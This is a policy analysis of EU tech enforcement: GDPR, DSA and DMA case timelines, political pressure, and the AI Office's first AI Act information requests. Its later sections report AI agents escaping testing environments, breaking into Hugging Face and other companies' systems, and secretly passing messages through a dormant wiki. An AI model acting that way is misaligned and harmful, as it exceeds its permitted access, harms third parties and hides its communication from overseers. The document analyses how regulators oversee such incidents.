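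The main argument against a deadline is that it could reduce the quality of the work. Uuk argues that a thorough evaluation takes time, especially if the model can recognise when it is being tested. A deadline would make overstretched officials more tempted to accept the developer's own results or drop the difficult part of a case. If the deadline were strict, a developer could also dispute every request for access until too little time remained for testing.

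Governments raised a similar concern about the GDPR deadlines in statements attached to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The Czech Republic regretted the "rigid deadlines" and the growing demands on authorities' staff, and Estonia warned of a heavier administrative burden. The AI Office is also short of staff and could have the same difficulty.

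These objections apply mostly to a deadline that ends the case when it expires. The Procedural Regulation avoids that problem by keeping late decisions valid, and the AI Office could have a similar rule. The Office might have 12 months to issue preliminary findings or close the case. This period would pause while a provider owed it information or access, and the Office would have to explain any overrun to the European Parliament. The limit would make unexplained delays visible, though it would not guarantee a quick decision. The Commission could probably introduce it by amending its own implementing regulation, without changing the AI Act.

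## The Commission's own record against large platforms

The Commission, which includes the AI Office, has policed large technology firms under two other laws since 2023. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and to be open about their advertising and design. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how "gatekeepers", such as the owners of the main app stores and search engines, can treat the businesses that depend on them.

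Under both laws the Commission investigates and fines the largest firms itself, wherever they have their European headquarters. So far it has been only somewhat faster than the data protection authorities, though it should be much faster if dividing cases between national authorities caused most of the GDPR's delays.

### X: seven months to the findings, seventeen more to the fine

The Commission opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, sent the company preliminary findings on 12 July 2024 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches. X sold its blue checkmark to anyone who paid, although users took it as a sign of a verified identity. X's public archive of advertisements was not transparent enough, and the company did not give researchers access to public data.

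An outsider could see much of this on the website, as with WhatsApp's privacy policy. The whole X case took just under 24 months, while Ireland's DPC spent 24 and a half months on its own part of the WhatsApp case. Because enforcement was central, the Commission didn't have to argue with other authorities, but its own work took about as long as Ireland's.

The rest of the original case is still open. It concerns X's handling of illegal content and its recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve documents and asked for technical access to the system, according to the Commission's log of DSA cases. In November 2026, almost three years after the case began, the log showed no preliminary findings on either subject.

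X and its owner, Elon Musk, have each asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. X alleges that the Commission investigated inadequately, misread the law and was biased in prosecuting the case, according to Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) describes these as the first challenges to DSA enforcement to reach that court. The Commission had held Musk and several of his companies jointly liable, reasoning that they form a single economic unit. The department objects that this ignores the legal separation between a company and its shareholders.

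The outcome could also affect whose turnover counts under the AI Act. A win against Musk would help the Commission's argument but wouldn't settle the question, because the two laws describe the liable company in different words.

The lawsuits have not stopped X from making changes. The Commission accepted X's action plan for correcting the breaches on 15 July 2026, seven months after the fine. In TikTok's privacy case, by contrast, Irish judges suspended the order to comply.

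Other companies had to wait to learn what the Commission had decided about X. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released the decision in January 2026, before the Commission had published it. The Commission's log now links to the decision. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) adds that the Commission presumes the evidence in its DSA cases to be confidential. A model developer trying to work out what counts as adequate safety testing would need prompt access to the reasoning in the AI Office's first decisions.

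The Commission opened a second case against X on 26 January 2026, about Grok, which is built into the platform. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to the service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. She argues that if the Commission can't secure real consequences over images of child abuse, which are plainly illegal, it has little chance with disinformation or addictive design.

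That is a fair test, and the Commission has not yet passed it. Ten months into the investigation, the case log listed no preliminary findings on Grok and no interim measures. X had restricted the image-editing feature shortly before the case opened, which may have made interim measures seem unnecessary.

OpenAI will soon have to write risk reports too. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online search engine. OpenAI will therefore answer to the Commission for ChatGPT under the DSA and for the underlying models under the AI Act.

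### TikTok Lite and the slower commitments

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app rewarded people for watching videos, and the Commission feared that the rewards would be addictive, especially for children. On 22 April it opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok suspended the programme two days later.

TikTok then promised to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute. The Commission made the promise binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, according to its *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme* (2024). Breaking the promise would infringe the DSA, so the Commission would not have to prove that the programme was harmful. A researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X* calls this kind of cooperation the ideal scenario,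 because it makes a fine unnecessary.

But commitments can be slow. AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, took 15 months to reach an agreement with the Commission, and the agreement covered only some of the allegations. TikTok took nearly 22 months to settle a dispute about its advertising archive, and then had up to a year to carry out some of its commitments, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

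Meta's case took the longest. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and accepted commitments 31 months later, on 30 November 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Facebook and Instagram users had needed between 11 and 20 clicks to report illegal content. Meta agreed to cut this to two, and it has another four months to make the change, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Shortening a form requires no new technology, so technical difficulty can't explain the delay.

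The TikTok Lite case probably ended quickly because the Commission was about to suspend a new, minor product that TikTok could easily do without. An AI developer might similarly give up an experimental feature, but it would fight much harder for its main model. The legal basis for interim measures by the AI Office is also less secure than under the DSA, which expressly provides for them.

### The DMA fines on Apple, Meta and Google

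On 25 March 2024 the Commission opened DMA investigations into Apple, Meta and Google. Thirteen months later, on 23 April 2025, it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. Apple had stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying a subscription and accepting personalised advertising, without offering a free version that used less of their data. Both companies challenged their fines in the General Court.

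Google's case took 28 months. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own shopping, hotel and other services in search results, and €430 million for restrictions on app developers much like Apple's. Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties, and it too could appeal.

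Under the DMA, the Commission must try to reach such decisions within 12 months, but missing this target does not invalidate them. The Commission missed it by a month with Apple and Meta and by 16 months with Google. The DSA has no time limit, as PYMNTS's *EC Deepens Investigation of AliExpress Compliance With Digital Services Act* reports.

A firmer deadline seems to work better. In January 2026 the Commission opened two specification proceedings to decide exactly how Google must share search data with rivals and open Android to competing AI services. The DMA allows six months for these, and the Commission published its proposed measures within three and finished on time. Specification proceedings do not assess whether a company broke the law and cannot end in a fine (European Commission, 2026), so they are easier cases. Still, they suggest that the Commission can settle difficult technical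 questions in six months when the law requires it.

The court stage will probably be long. The competition case over Android lasted eight years, and the judges reduced the Commission's €4.34 billion fine by only 5%, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). But the General Court annulled Commission fines of about €1 billion each on Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, and one of €1.49 billion on Google in 2024. A central enforcer's fine can therefore still fail in court if the evidence behind it is weak.

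### How the durations compare

The table counts the months from the formal opening of each case to the regulator's decision, leaving out the courts.

| Case | Law | Opened | Decided | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite, commitments | DSA | April 2024 | August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Apple, €500 million | DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 |
| Meta, €200 million | DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 |
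| AliExpress, commitments | DSA | March 2024 | June 2025 | 15 |
| Temu, €200 million | DSA | October 2024 | May 2026 | 19 |
| TikTok advertising archive, commitments | DSA | February 2024 | December 2025 | 22 |
| X, €120 million | DSA | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 |
| Google, €890 million | DMA | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 |
| AliExpress, €550 million | DSA | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 |
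| Meta reporting tools, commitments | DSA | April 2024 | November 2026 | 31 |
| Amazon, €746 million | GDPR | April 2019 | July 2021 | 27 |
| WhatsApp transparency, €225 million | GDPR | December 2018 | August 2021 | 32 |
| Meta data transfers, €1.2 billion | GDPR | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 |
| TikTok data transfers, €530 million | GDPR | September 2021 | May 2025 | 44 |
| WhatsApp terms of service, €5.5 million | GDPR | May 2018 | January 2023 | 56 |

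The median time to a fine is about 21 months under the DSA and DMA and 33 months in these GDPR cases. The real difference is probably smaller, because the Commission often requests information before it formally opens a case. Counting from those requests adds two months to the X case and about four to the Temu and AliExpress cases.

The table also leaves out unfinished cases, which tend to be the slow ones. On 3 December 2026 the Commission sent Meta preliminary findings about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, in a case it opened in April 2024. Under the procedure described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta can inspect the file and reply, and the national regulators' board gives its view. If the Commission takes as long from this stage as it did with Temu, a fine would come about 41 months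 after the case opened. Slow GDPR inquiries are missing from the table for the same reason, so both medians are too low.

The Commission also has more freedom than a data protection authority to choose its cases. It does not have to investigate every complaint, and it can split a large case and decide the easy parts first, as it did with X. A data protection authority can do the same in inquiries it opens itself, but it must still answer complaints on difficult subjects.

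The DSA also gives the Commission better evidence to start from, since the largest platforms must assess their own risks every year and hand over the results. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes one such assessment, in which Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site. Many of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained dangerous chemicals or parts that could choke a child.

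This was the Commission's quickest DSA fine, and it is a good example for the AI Office to follow, since the Office can also have outside experts check a company's risk assessment. But no test for whether an AI model might help to make a weapon is as settled as the standard laboratory tests for an unsafe charger.

The AI Office will therefore probably avoid the months that disputes between regulators add, but the DSA and DMA cases suggest that a contested decision will still take at least a year and a half. The Commission took that long with a DSA team nearly four times the size of the AI Office's two main enforcement units.

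### Two meanings of independence

The EU treaties and the GDPR both require data protection authorities to be independent. The GDPR forbids them to take instructions from anyone and requires each to have its own staff and budget.

The Court of Justice has read the independence requirement strictly. In 2010 it ruled for the Commission in a case against Germany, whose state governments oversaw the authorities that supervised private companies' use of data. The judges considered the risk of political influence enough to compromise an authority's independence. They also worried that a state government might favour companies important to the local economy.

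The Commission itself would fail that test. The treaties require it to be independent, but mainly in the sense that its members may not take orders from national governments. It is meant to have policies of its own, including on trade and industry, and the European Parliament can dismiss it. Henna Virkkunen, its Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, is responsible both for helping European AI firms grow and for overseeing enforcement of the DSA and the AI Act against them and their American rivals.

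This mix of roles could make the Commission too lenient, or harsher on an American company than the evidence justifies, as X alleges. Even if the Commission is fair, any company it fines can cite its conflicting roles in court. Formal independence would not remove every suspicion, as the criticism of Ireland's DPC shows.

### Pressure from Washington

American officials have openly opposed the EU's enforcement against American platforms. The day before the X fine, Vice President JD Vance wrote that the EU "should be supporting free speech not attacking American companies over garbage", as Kroet reported. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States. In July 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs over the Google fine, and in September the Justice Department applied to support X in court.

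The Commission denies that any of this affects its decisions. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters in September that it enforced the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). He did not expect the X case to affect the tariff talks. Throughout the 2025 negotiations, the Commission maintained that its digital rules were not up for discussion.

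The best evidence against this denial comes from a competition case. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the Commission had postponed a fine on Google's advertising technology business after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. The EU was waiting for the United States to lower tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine later that week. A trade official had apparently delayed a finished decision, but only by a few days.

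The evidence about X is weaker. The Financial Times reported in July 2025, citing unnamed officials, that the Commission had delayed concluding its investigation while it negotiated with Washington. The Commission fined X five months later. The officials may well have been right, but the Commission denied any connection and no public document proves one.

If trade pressure delays decisions, the delay should be clearest after the preliminary findings, when the Commission has set out its case and mainly has to hear the company and decide. The next table gives the length of that stage for every DSA and DMA fine discussed above.

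| Company | Preliminary findings | Fine | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | June 2024 | April 2025 | 10 |
| Meta | July 2024 | April 2025 | 10 |
| Temu | July 2025 | May 2026 | 10 |
| AliExpress | June 2025 | July 2026 | 13 |
| Google | March 2025 | July 2026 | 16 |
| X | July 2024 | December 2025 | 17 |

The two longest delays involve American companies and span the tense trade negotiations of 2025. But the Commission fined Apple and Meta, which are also American, three weeks after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. With only six cases, the pattern could reflect either delay under pressure or chance.

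Critics also suspect that the Commission kept its DMA fines small to avoid provoking Washington. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, but Apple's and Meta's were each about 0.15% and Google's was about 0.25%. These are smaller shares than in the largest GDPR cases against Meta and TikTok, although the GDPR's cap is only 4%. The fines may instead be small because the DMA was new and the companies had not been breaking it for long. The Commission reduced even the fine against AliExpress, a Chinese company, because the DSA was new, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026). The first fines under the AI Act may be small because that law is new too.

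Chinese-owned marketplaces account for €750 million (86%) of the €870 million in DSA fines. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns counterfeit clothes, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics. These products are easier to prove illegal than a social network's design, and no government defends them as free speech, so the 86% figure is poor evidence that the Commission favours American companies.

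American pressure has probably delayed some decisions, but there is little evidence that it has stopped any. The Commission fined X the day after Vance's warning and Google during a trade dispute. Outsiders cannot judge how many investigations the Commission never opened. It has sent Amazon three requests for information under the DSA, the last in July 2024, and has not started a case, though Amazon's answers may have been satisfactory.

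Delay would also do more harm under the AI Act. Google's advertising fine was no less effective for being a few days late, but if the AI Office wanted to restrict an American model that people were using to carry out cyberattacks, a trade commissioner's objection could leave the model in use while the damage was happening.

### A separate enforcement agency

One proposed remedy is to move enforcement from the Commission to an independent EU agency. Julian Jaursch, a policy researcher in Berlin, argued for a European platform oversight agency in 2021, while legislators were still negotiating the DSA. A broader version would combine the Commission's DSA, DMA and AI Act teams. The agency would open cases and set fines itself, under a director whom commissioners could not instruct or easily dismiss. The Commission would still propose laws and negotiate trade.

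The agency would also have practical advantages. The same officials could oversee both ChatGPT as a search engine and the model behind it. American negotiators would have less reason to ask the Commission for leniency, since the Commission could no longer grant it, and a company alleging political bias would have a weaker case.

The main legal obstacle comes from *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a European institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The Court applied this principle more flexibly in 2014, when it upheld the power of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, to ban certain kinds of short selling in emergencies, because the law set detailed conditions for doing so.

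ESMA can also fine credit rating agencies. The law lists the infringements, sets a basic fine for each and specifies how much to raise or lower it, which leaves ESMA little discretion. Legislators could write similar rules for a developer that ignores a request for information, but they would struggle to write them for the central question under the AI Act, whether a provider has reduced a systemic risk far enough. Answering that requires judging how much danger Europe should accept in exchange for a useful technology, and *Meroni* reserves that kind of judgment for the institutions. The treaties don't mention supervisors for AI, so the argument that supporters of a central privacy authority make against this limit doesn't apply to AI.

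Some objections are political. If the agency took a widely used model off the market, people would reasonably expect someone answerable to the European Parliament to defend the decision. A small agency might also be more exposed to American retaliation than the Commission, which can threaten tariffs of its own. There is also a practical objection: an agency would not automatically solve the hiring problem, because EU agencies generally use the same pay scales as the Commission.

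A new agency would also take years to set up. The EU adopted the law creating its Anti-Money Laundering Authority in 2024, and the authority will start supervising financial firms directly only in 2028. On that timetable, an agency approved in 2027 would take its first cases in 2031. To create it, legislators would have to reopen the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act, which would give companies and foreign governments a chance to get those rules weakened.

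The EU's system for failing banks offers a compromise. An independent agency, the Single Resolution Board, draws up the plan for closing or rescuing a bank, and the plan takes effect only if the Commission endorses it. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that this endorsement gives the plan its legal force, which keeps the arrangement within the limits of *Meroni*. An AI agency could likewise draft a fine or a restriction on a model, and the Commission would have a few weeks to approve it or publish its reasons for refusing. The Commission could still give in to a tariff threat, but it would have to overrule the agency's experts publicly.

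## The AI Office's first information requests, to OpenAI, Anthropic and others

The AI Office first used its enforcement powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it received them. It sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, and later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

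### A year of talks without powers

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with providers about how they assessed and reduced the risks of their models. It also received information, partly because a provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. Before enforcement began, the European Commission announced that the dialogues would continue and, "if anything, intensify". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the approach in this period very cooperative. His firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he saw it from their side.

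The talks about Anthropic's Mythos model show the limits of cooperation. Mythos can find and exploit flaws in software, and in spring 2026 Anthropic allowed only selected organisations to use it. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that on 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee that discussions with Anthropic had not yet produced access. OpenAI saw an opportunity and offered the Commission access to its own new model, which had similar abilities. A Commission spokesperson said that after August the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

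Commission officials were due to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to Mythos, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Four days later the Commission confirmed that it had held several productive meetings about possible access for EU bodies (Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. ENISA helps defend European networks, and its access would not by itself let the AI Office check whether Anthropic had properly assessed the model's risks.

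Anthropic may have had good reasons for caution, since each additional user of such a model increases the risk of a leak. But while access was voluntary, the AI Office could examine only the models that developers chose to share, and OpenAI offered access just when doing so would embarrass a rival.

### The August requests

Commission spokespeople confirmed that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Not all of them received the same questions.

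More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright law. Henna Virkkunen said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wrote to them because they had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Informal contact had therefore failed even on a fairly simple duty, although some of the missing summaries may be for older models that are still in their grace period.

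The Commission also asked developers of the most advanced models about their duties under Article 55. Its questions covered how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October Virkkunen added that the security questions cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

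Mätzler reports that each letter had the title "Simple request for information". "Simple request" is a technical term in competition cases and under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can fine a company for answering a simple request falsely, but it must repeat the request in a formal decision before it can fine the company for not answering. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which a company risks a fine for not answering only after a second request.

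The AI Act's wording is stricter. Article 91 obliges a provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, without distinguishing a first request from a second. The two steps therefore seem to be the Commission's choice. The choice is sensible, because a company fined over the first letter could argue that the word "simple" had misled it.

### The escaped agents and the second round of questions

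In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had left its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both developers told the Commission before the public, according to officials quoted in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

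Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

The date of these requests is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic probably received their first letters when everyone else did, and the public learned of them in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) places the requests in October, but in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the same subjects she had described in August, which were security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use.

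In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson answered that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The next table separates facts the Commission has confirmed from those that rest on press reports.

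| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Before 31 July | Both companies tell the Commission about the breaches | Confirmed by Commission officials |
| 24 August | Requests go to more than 30 companies | Number confirmed by a spokesman; date from Mätzler |
| By 12 October | OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms are among the recipients | Confirmed by Virkkunen |
| By 14 October | The AI Office finds the companies' voluntary documents insufficient | Reported by Euronews |
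| By 24 November | OpenAI and Anthropic receive further questions about the incidents | Confirmed by a spokesperson |
| By 6 December | Both companies have replied | Confirmed by a spokesperson |
| December or January | Formal proceedings may open | Reported by Bloomberg from unnamed sources |

The European Commission's procedural rules let it question a provider and evaluate its models without opening proceedings. Opening proceedings would mean it was considering a fine, and if it then found no grounds for one, it would have to issue a decision closing the case. The median time to a fine under the EU's two platform laws is 21 months. At that pace, a case opened in December 2026 or January 2027 would end in September or October 2028.

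American officials have attacked the Commission's fines on American platforms, but they would find it harder to call the AI Office's requests hostile. On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

### Does the AI Act cover a model still being tested?

Both breaches happened during testing and, according to Euronews, before the models were on the EU market. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research before release.

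Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, told Euronews that the law very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping. The act's wording supports his view, because it defines placing a model on the market in terms of supplying it for commercial use, and nobody supplies a model that breaks out. OpenAI has a particularly good defence, because it said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

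An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission does not intend to police testing itself, a narrower position than its critics suggest. But the official considers the AI Act enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus leaving a laboratory. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a good argument for having a law that covers escapes, but it doesn't show that the AI Act is that law. An effect on the market is different from being placed on it. Better arguments for the Commission can be found elsewhere in the act:

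- Article 55 tells providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before a model is finished. But these rules may have in mind only models that eventually reach the market.
- Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent loose on the internet is certainly in the real world. The act, however, defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape.
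- A model may already be in service inside the company. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. On this reading, the exemption covers only the period before any deployment. It would not help the Commission against a developer that was merely testing the model.

The Commission could more safely build its case on models that European customers already use, by asking whether a developer revised its risk assessments for those models after learning what an unreleased one had done. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is close to this argument. The exemption would also protect a developer much less if it was testing a model it already sold.

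Scannell is probably right about a model that stays in development and never goes on sale. The Commission has a stronger case where the same model, or a closely related one, later reached the European market. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the questions, so no judge has had to decide whether they had to. That issue will arise immediately if the Commission imposes a fine. The AI Office could lose over when the act began to apply to a model, though not over where the developer has its office, which is how the Italian authority lost to OpenAI.

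If the courts side with Scannell, the AI Office will have no power over some of the most dangerous experiments until the models are released, and victims will have to rely on other laws. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has already sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### A quick start to an investigation

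The AI Office took its first formal step 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened its WhatsApp inquiry six and a half months after the GDPR began to apply, but that inquiry is more fairly compared with the opening of proceedings by the European Commission. If the European Commission opens proceedings in December or January, it will have taken four to six months, only slightly less than the DPC took.

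The Office also had a head start because it had been talking to providers for a year and could prepare its questions before August, while many of the problems at Facebook or WhatsApp came to data protection authorities as complaints. Sending a letter is also the easiest part of a case. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued its emergency order against ChatGPT ten days after the leak, whereas the AI Office has asked about the July breaches but has not publicly ordered any action. The companies may have corrected the problem themselves.

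Judging by the GDPR record, the investigation and drafting will be slow, and the courts will be slower. Four months is too short a time to test either prediction. Four months into the WhatsApp inquiry, the Irish investigator had not yet sent the company a draft report, and no one could have known then that the case would still be in court in 2026.

The two companies under the most visible pressure in the first months have both signed the Code of Practice in full, although non-signatories were expected to attract more questions. The Office evidently gave more weight to the break-ins by these companies' agents than to their signatures. The expectation could still prove right, since the Commission has not disclosed how many questions Meta and the other non-signatories received.

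The Chinese firms may test the Office's authority before OpenAI or Anthropic does. Virkkunen said several had received binding requests but did not name them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). If one of them answers that EU law does not apply to it, as the companies behind DeepSeek told the Garante, the Office will have to decide whether to fine a company that may have few assets in Europe.

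### Are compliance dialogues like Irish settlements?

A technical compliance dialogue, like the amicable resolutions that end most cross-border complaints in Ireland, can fix a problem without establishing whether anyone broke the law. A developer can improve its tests after a private conversation without anyone deciding whether the old tests were illegal, so other developers learn nothing about what the law requires.

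An Irish settlement usually resolves one person's complaint about their own data, whereas a dialogue with the AI Office covers practices that affect everyone who uses a model, and the Office can return to the subject at any time. It did so with OpenAI and Anthropic, moving from cooperation to compulsion when the documents they had provided voluntarily proved insufficient. Irish critics would have liked the DPC to make that move as readily.

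The dialogue lacks one protection that outsiders have in an Irish settlement, where a complainant can refuse the outcome and demand a decision. The dialogue has no complainant, so only the Office can object that the developer has promised too little.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent its request to every provider because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. This approach rewards companies for talking early and saves the Office work, but the most cooperative companies may have answered the fewest binding questions. The Commission can fine a provider for a false answer to a formal request, but Article 101 does not mention false statements in an informal dialogue. With little effort, the Commission could check what a cooperative company had said informally by occasionally sending it a formal request.

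The dialogues that end successfully matter most when comparing the AI Office with Ireland's data protection authority, but they are also the hardest to judge because they leave no public trace. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Office persuaded several developers to correct serious weaknesses or merely accepted polite assurances.

### What companies report and what others find

The Commission knew of the July breaches because OpenAI and Anthropic reported them, but it learned of another incident because outside researchers discovered it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways nobody intended. According to The Next Web, Reuters found that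 the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before disclosing it.

OpenAI also sent the Commission an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. The act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets a limit of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents on the wiki stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear which limit applied, if any did. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. That may be true, but OpenAI signed the code and could have asked the AI Office what to do.

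In November the Commission was still asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, which shows how heavily it depends on the companies it supervises. Data protection authorities have the same weakness, since they often learn of a leak only from the company or the press. But they also receive thousands of complaints from people who notice that something has gone wrong with their own data. Complaints are less likely to reveal an agent sending messages through an abandoned website, because few people would notice it.

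On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control (European Commission). According to Euronews, the experts warned Virkkunen that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

Three channels could give the AI Office information that developers leave out.

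The Commission opened a whistleblower tool for the AI Act in late November 2025 (Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of a provider can use it to report a breach anonymously and in any official EU language. Until 2 August 2026, as the Commission warned, people who broke a confidentiality agreement by using the tool had no legal protection against retaliation (Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*). The EU's Whistleblower Directive now covers them. An engineer in California, where most of the relevant work happens, will probably gain little from European employment protection.

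A downstream provider that wants to complain about the provider of the model it uses must email a signed form, explain why it qualifies and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach (PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*). It may notice that the model's documentation is poor, but it will rarely know what happened during the developer's internal tests.

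Anyone, including consumers and public interest organisations, can use the general complaint tool, even with no professional connection to the provider (Latvijas Banka). But the tool does not cover the models themselves.

The researchers who found the wiki would not have fit well into any of the three. They did not work for OpenAI or build products on its models. To use the public tool, they would have had to argue that the agents were an AI system within the Office's remit. A simple reporting form for independent researchers would cost the Office very little.

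### Checking what the companies say

More reports would not let the Office check whether a developer's own claims are true. In an open letter to the EU's national leaders in November 2026, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA called for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. Uuk reports that the letter also urges the Commission to follow its information requests with its other powers where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

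The computing power used in training helps to determine whether a model belongs to the most capable class, so a developer that understated it could avoid the strictest duties. Evaluation results are the main evidence that a model is safe enough to release. The Office could check the reported computing power against data centre records and repeat a sample of the reported tests on the model. It would not need to repeat them all, because a developer that doesn't know which tests the Office will choose has a reason to report every one honestly.

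The Commission did something similar when it had products from Temu tested instead of relying on the marketplace's own risk assessment. It said it had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, so it was still relying on their answers.

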